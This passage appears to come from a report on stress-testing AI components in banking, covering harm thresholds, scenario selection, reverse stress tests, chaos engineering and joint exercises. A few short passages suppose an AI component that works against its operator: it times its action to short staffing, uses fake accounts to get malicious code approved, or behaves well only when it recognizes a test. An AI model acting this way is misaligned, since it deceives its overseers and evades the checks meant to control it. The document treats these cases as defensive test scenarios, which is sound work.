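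A manager might ask why the bank chose 20,000 blocked payments instead of 15,000 or 25,000. Many thresholds in use are open to the same question. For example, *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when the population stability index, a measure of change in a medical model's data, exceeds 0.25, or when accuracy differs by more than 10 percent between groups of patients. Neither threshold measures how many patients would be harmed. A large change in the data may do no damage, and even a small one may affect the patients for whom mistakes are most dangerous.

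Specialists have not settled how to set such a tolerance either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the US standards agency NIST, where participants called for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. The paper lists the lack of these as a gap in current practice. It also lists as a barrier the shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a model's output with.

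The same objection applies to limits on downtime. The FCA found that impact tolerances varied widely across firms, with little explanation of when harm becomes intolerable, but few people would conclude that banks should have no limit on outages. It is better to require a reason for the number, and a harm-based tolerance provides one that others can dispute. If the bank says that 20,000 blocked payments means a five-day wait, a customer group can argue that five days is too long, whereas it would have much more trouble arguing about an index of 0.25.

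The bank can also check whether the exact number affects what it should do. Its response takes 1.75 days if the first sample raises the alarm.

| Tolerable backlog | Time to breach if staff release 4,000 a day | Time to breach if they release none |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 20,000 | 3.3 days | 2 days |
| 25,000 | 4.2 days | 2.5 days |

If staff can release 4,000 a day, the response is fast enough at all three limits, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. If reviewers rely on the failed model, the response is too slow for the lowest limit. Giving reviewers information that does not come from the model would move the bank from the last column to the middle one, and would help more than months of debate about whether 15,000 is right.

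Setting the limit still takes judgment, because no calculation can establish how many delayed wages are as bad as one payment to a sanctioned person. Two careful boards might choose different limits, but each should choose before a failure and record its reasons. A manager who sets the limit during an incident will be tempted to set it just above the current backlog, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption when its interest-rate risk looked too high.

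An operator that sets no limit may have one imposed by others. In August 2025, PayPal's filter for fraudulent payments reportedly failed, and unchecked requests to take money from customers' accounts reached German banks. The payments kept flowing until the banks decided that they had seen too many suspicious ones. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* relays a German newspaper's report that the filter failed late in the week and that banks began blocking PayPal payments the following Monday. The newspaper put the total at more than €10 billion, while a banking source gave a range from hundreds of millions to billions.

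## How to choose scenarios, and what no scenario can cover

The German banks that blocked PayPal's payments had to set their limit during an incident. A bank that sets its limit in advance still has to decide which failures to test it against, and it can run only a few full tests a year. It can choose these failures in five main ways.

| Method | Procedure | What it needs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
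| Replaying history | Apply a past incident to today's service | A detailed account of the incident | Anything that has not happened yet |
| Expert judgment | Ask people who know the service what could go wrong, then make their answers harsher | Staff from every part of the service, and records of near misses | Whatever the experts leave out |
| Formal search | Calculate the most harmful combination within a set distance of normal | Records that show averages, spreads and correlations, and a model of the harm | Events with no records |
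| Reverse stress test | Define a failure of the service and work back to its causes | A map of everything the service depends on | Failures nobody defined, and causes missing from the map |
| Removing a component | Take it away without giving a cause, then take away more, or for longer | The same map | Components that stay and do harm |

### History and expert judgment

Nobody can dismiss a past event as implausible, but Flood and Korenko (2013) point out in *Systematic Scenario Selection* that managers have probably already prepared for a repeat of it. A bank that replays Cloudflare's outage with an oversized data file will pass if it has since capped the size of its files. It would learn more by keeping the mechanism, a bad file that quickly reaches every machine, and changing the details. For example, the file could be the normal size but have half its entries out of date.

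Experts can devise scenarios that go beyond past events. The Investment Association's *Scenario Testing* (2021), a guide from the trade body for UK investment managers, advises firms to build a library of scenarios from incidents, near misses and risk registers. Firms can then add complications, such as a peak period or a second failure. The guide's example library has ten main scenarios, including mass staff absence, the failure of an important supplier, a large cyberattack and a lockdown. The lockdown would probably not have been on the list two years earlier. None of the ten involves a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers, although a data integrity problem is included as an optional complication.

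People are also bad at noticing such gaps. In *Fault Trees*, a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people evaluated diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had branches for specific problems, such as a weak battery, and one for "all other problems". When the researchers left out some of the specific branches, people should have given much more weight to "all other problems", but they were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". The study was about cars, but a manager reading a tidy list of AI failures could easily make the same mistake.

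As a rough check, the bank can have two teams list possible failures separately. Suppose one team lists 20 and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 25. The second team found half of the failures the first team listed. If it also found half of all possible failures, there are 30 in total, and both teams missed 5. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues tend to think of the same things.

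### Searching for the most harmful plausible case

Formal search replaces the experts' choice with a calculation. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, first set how far from normal a scenario may be, and then look for the most harmful one within that distance. They measure distance in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies, and allow for correlation. For two factors that are x and y standard deviations above their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the distance is

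√((x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)).

If both factors are two standard deviations above average, this simplifies to √(8 ÷ (1 + ρ)). The distance is 2.83 if they are uncorrelated and 2.31 at a correlation of 0.5. Positive correlation makes the joint shock more plausible because the factors are more often high at the same time. If one factor is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, a correlation of 0.5 increases the distance to 4.

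Our bank handles 30,000 payments an hour and holds 1 percent of them for analysts, who can review 400 an hour. Suppose volume has a standard deviation of 3,000 payments and the share held has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The correlation between the two is 0.5, because busy days also bring more unusual payments.

| Scenario | Distance from normal | Payments held per hour |
|---|---|---|
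| Volume up 2.5 standard deviations, share held unchanged | 2.89 | 375 |
| Volume up 2.5, share held up 1.25 | 2.50 | 422 |
| Both up 2 | 2.31 | 432 |
| Both up 2.17 | 2.50 | 444 |

The first scenario, which a manager thinking only about volume would pick, is the least plausible of the four and the least harmful, since the analysts keep up. Breuer and colleagues show that when a tester fixes some factors, the most plausible values for the others are their expected values given the fixed ones. The second scenario follows this rule, and the analysts fall behind. The last scenario is the most harmful one within 2.5 standard deviations.

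A hand-picked scenario can greatly understate the possible loss. Breuer and colleagues tested a model €1 million portfolio of Swiss franc loans to borrowers who use euros. A hand-picked recession, 5.42 standard deviations from normal, reduced the expected profit on riskier loans from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced an expected loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulations required. The main danger was a sharp rise in the franc, which increased what borrowers owed in euros and caused more of them to default. In the worst scenario 4 standard deviations from normal, about a third of the loss came from factors moving together, and tests of one factor at a time would have missed that part.

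### Where no distribution exists

The search works only if the bank can estimate averages, spreads and correlations. It has the records to do this for payment volumes, but not for the withdrawal of its AI provider, which may never have happened. It makes no sense to ask how many standard deviations from normal that event is. Updates to the AI cause a similar problem, because the old version's errors may be of little use in predicting the new version's.

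Even long records can mislead. Flood and Korenko warn that a sudden change in how a system behaves can invalidate past data. For example, from September 2011, Switzerland's central bank prevented the franc from rising above a set level against the euro, so recent data would have made a sharp rise look almost impossible. In January 2015 the bank dropped the limit without warning, and the franc rose by more than 10 percent in a day.

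Newer methods rely less on ordinary days but still need data. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) uses a model of extreme events to judge how plausible a scenario is. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) estimates spreads and correlations from the 5 percent of past days that most resemble the stressed scenario. A bank with two years of daily records would have about 36 such days.

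These methods would be even less suitable for an AI component that worked against its operator. It could wait for a day when analysts were already short-staffed, so correlations in its past behavior would not help predict when it would act.

### Working backward and removing components

In a reverse stress test, the tester chooses the outcome first and so does not have to guess how harmful a scenario will be. According to FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, the ECB asked 110 banks to run one in 2026. Each had to find a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points.

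Our bank might define failure as 800 held payments waiting after four hours, which means the queue has to grow by 200 an hour. This would happen if the model held twice as many payments as usual, or if 15 of the 20 analysts were missing. It would also happen if the model held 50% more payments than usual while eight analysts were off sick. If the bank tested those last two problems separately, it would pass both tests, with queues of only 200 and 240, but together they would produce a queue of 840.

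A mathematical reverse test usually looks for the single most plausible scenario that causes a chosen failure. A bank that prepares only for that scenario may remain exposed to others that are almost as plausible. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore also collects scenarios similar to the most plausible one. A reverse test also misses scenarios that don't cause the chosen failure. For example, a bank that starts from a long queue will not find a model that releases payments it should hold, because that model makes the queue shorter.

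The FCA has suggested starting more simply, by assuming that a resource is unavailable, whatever the cause. A firm can then assume that several are unavailable at once. If a bank's payment screening depends on 12 resources, there are 66 possible pairs and 220 groups of three. The bank can work through the pairs on paper and run full tests only on those that share a supplier, a building or staff.

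This method covers every cause of an absence, including those nobody has imagined. But sometimes the cause affects the response. In an example from a 2024 Investment Association guide, a team is away because of illness, so the firm should ask which other teams might fall ill. Similarly, if the screening model is unavailable because its provider went bankrupt, the provider's other products may soon become unavailable too.

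### Plausible conditions and severe outcomes

UK financial firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in a severe but plausible disruption. Steven Hine, a resilience specialist, argues in Risk and Resilience Hub's *Scenario Testing* (2026) that plausibility is a property of the conditions, while severity is an outcome that firms discover by testing. Losing a supplier for 24 hours may sound moderate, but in a proper test, manual queues grow quickly and the firm misses deadlines. A firm that labeled the scenario "moderate" beforehand might never test it seriously.

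Supervisors of capital tests treat severity differently. The ECB measures it before any bank reports a loss, by comparing a scenario with past extremes and with forecasts of what the economy might do. The ECB found that, by this measure, EU test scenarios became harsher over time, peaked in 2023 and stabilized in 2025. This method is useful when many banks face the same recession and there are decades of economic data. It would help our bank much less, because the harm from losing an AI provider depends mostly on the bank's own fallback.

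Taken literally, though, Hine's definition makes the UK rule impossible to follow. If a disruption is severe only when it breaches the tolerance, no firm can stay within its tolerance in a severe disruption. Members of the Investment Association similarly worried that regulators would expect firms to keep making scenarios harsher until they failed.

The bank can avoid both problems by writing down the conditions, and why they are plausible, before the test. It then makes the conditions worse in steps until the service fails. The bank needs to pass the first step, and the later steps show how much more the service can withstand. The Bank of England has published a list of ways to vary severity, including the length of the disruption, the time of day, the number of firms affected and the failure of the first backup.

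The FCA seems to want this kind of evidence. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* reports that the FCA praised firms that tested scenarios in which they would breach their tolerances. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) reports that some firms told the FCA they could recover from any scenario but gave no evidence of sufficient testing. The FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve such a statement.

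People still judge plausibility by what they have seen. Before July 2026, few banks would have accepted a scenario in which an AI model uses fake accounts to get malicious code approved. The FCA notes that scenarios that once seemed implausible may now be more likely. A bank can ask whether each step of a scenario is possible with its current systems and which safeguard would stop it, rather than whether it has happened before. The scenario is worth testing if nobody can name the safeguard.

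### A scenario set for payment screening

Together, the following scenarios cover all five kinds of AI failure. The bank should run the first two on a copy of its systems before trying them on live payments.

| Scenario | What testers inject | What they measure | Who knows in advance | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider gone for a day | A block on every connection to the provider, from the start of payday | Payments completed each hour, and time to clear the backlog | Test controllers and the manager on duty | Any urgent payment, or more than 1 percent of all payments, waits over four hours |
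| Provider gone for good | The same block, with notice that the service will not return | Weeks until a replacement is ready, and staff needed until then | Everyone involved | The fallback cannot last until the replacement is ready |
| Quiet error after an update | Invented payments with wrong scores, in the live queue | Hours until staff notice, decide and switch | Test controllers | The response takes longer than the bank's harm limit allows |
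| Same fault at every bank | A simulated failure of one provider at all the banks at once | Demand for each shared fallback, compared with its capacity | The regulator and a few controllers at each bank | Urgent payments are still waiting at the end of the day |
| Agents amplify a surge | Simulated customer agents that resend held payments, more often in each run | The resend rate at which analysts fall behind, and duplicate payments | Everyone knows it is a simulation, but only controllers know when the surge starts | The queue keeps growing after the surge ends, or a payment goes out twice |
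| Component works against the bank | Testers using the component's account and permissions, on a copy | Damage before anything stops them, and whether the fallback still works | Test controllers | Testers get past a limit, alter records unnoticed or keep access after removal |

The first two scenarios differ in the staff they require as well as in length. Suppose the old rules engine takes over and holds 900 payments an hour, while the analysts review 400. After little more than three hours, each newly held payment will wait over four hours for review. By the end of an eight-hour day, 4,000 are waiting. If the model then returns and holds its usual 300 an hour, the analysts can reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour, so they need another 40 working hours to clear it. If the model never returns, the bank needs 45 analysts instead of 20. It could cover a bad day with overtime, but not the ten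 weeks it takes to replace the model.

The bank can run the last scenario without believing that its AI is hostile. People play the AI component because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Unlike outside attackers, who first have to break in, they should start with access to everything the component can reach. They should also use automated tools, because a person cannot match the speed of an agent that takes 10,000 actions an hour.

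### Tests without notice

The bank should tell staff that surprise tests happen, but not when a quiet error will begin. A few controllers must know the start time, including someone who can stop the test immediately. They should warn the provider and the regulator if either might mistake the drill for a real failure.

Frequent drills may also lead staff to mistake a real failure for a drill. If the bank holds a drill every month and has a real failure once every two years, 24 of every 25 alarms will be drills. Staff should treat every alarm as real until a controller tells them otherwise, and the controllers need an agreed phrase that means a real failure has begun during a drill.

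### Deliberate faults in live systems

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a live system to find its weaknesses. Netflix made the practice famous in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as payments completed per minute, and predict that it will hold steady. They then cause a fault for a small share of users, compare the measure for those users with the measure for everyone else, and stop if it drops too far.

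Our bank could block the model's answers for 1 percent of its payments, or 300 an hour. A test that stops automatically after ten minutes would affect about 50 payments, which the analysts could clear in half an hour with their spare capacity. Such a small test should not pose the material risk of disruption that the PRA tells firms to avoid.

A hospital can't run such experiments as freely. In the emergency department discussed earlier, 30 patients a day need urgent treatment, or about one an hour. Even an hour-long live test with wrong rankings could endanger an urgent patient, and it would include far too few of them to show how often nurses catch the errors. Seeing 60 urgent patients would take two days. The hospital should test wrong rankings on past patients' records. It could still remove the model from live use for a short time, with extra nurses on duty.

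On a power grid, a deliberate fault uses up reserve that protects against a real one. The grid operator in our earlier example keeps 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve in case it loses an 800-megawatt station. A test that makes AI agents shift 200 megawatts in the wrong direction would use all the reserve beyond those 800 megawatts. The operator could test more safely on a mild night when the largest station running produces only 500 megawatts, but the result would be poor evidence about a cold winter evening. The operator would have to test those conditions in a simulator.

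### Tests that no single operator can run

Suppose eight banks use the same screening model and all plan to switch to the same second provider. Each bank needs to screen 30,000 payments an hour, and the second provider can handle 90,000. Any bank that tests the switch by itself will pass. If all eight switch at once, they will need to screen 240,000 payments an hour, and the provider can handle only 37.5 percent of them. The FCA reports that some firms have tested jointly with their suppliers, but a joint test by one bank and one supplier would not reveal this shortage unless the supplier disclosed how much capacity it had promised to other customers.

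The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario is already a suitable kind of exercise. Different types of financial firms work through the same shock, and the Bank studies their combined effect. The first exercise covered the effect on UK markets, not the resilience of individual firms, according to A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* (2024). The second, on private markets, should finish in 2027 and includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

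Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise. The report relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision.

An exercise about market turmoil would not by itself show whether payments could continue, but the Bank of England could use the same approach for a failed screening model. Each bank would report how it planned to respond, and the Bank of England would add up the demand for each fallback, tell the banks about any shortage, and ask them to respond again. Health authorities could do the same for hospitals that share a triage model and plan to send patients to one another.

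### Failures outside the scenario set

The bank can use its own incidents to estimate how much its scenarios miss. Suppose it has 20 minor problems with AI components in a year, and six of them resemble none of its scenarios. This suggests that the scenarios miss about 30 percent of such problems, although the true share could be from about 12 to 54 percent. The share could be higher for severe failures, which may be more unusual than minor ones.

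An independent fallback and limits that the component cannot change help even with failures nobody predicted, but they don't prevent wrong answers within the limits. The bank can look for those errors by reviewing a random sample of real payments. If analysts review 300 payments and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all decisions are wrong, but that could still be about 300 payments an hour.
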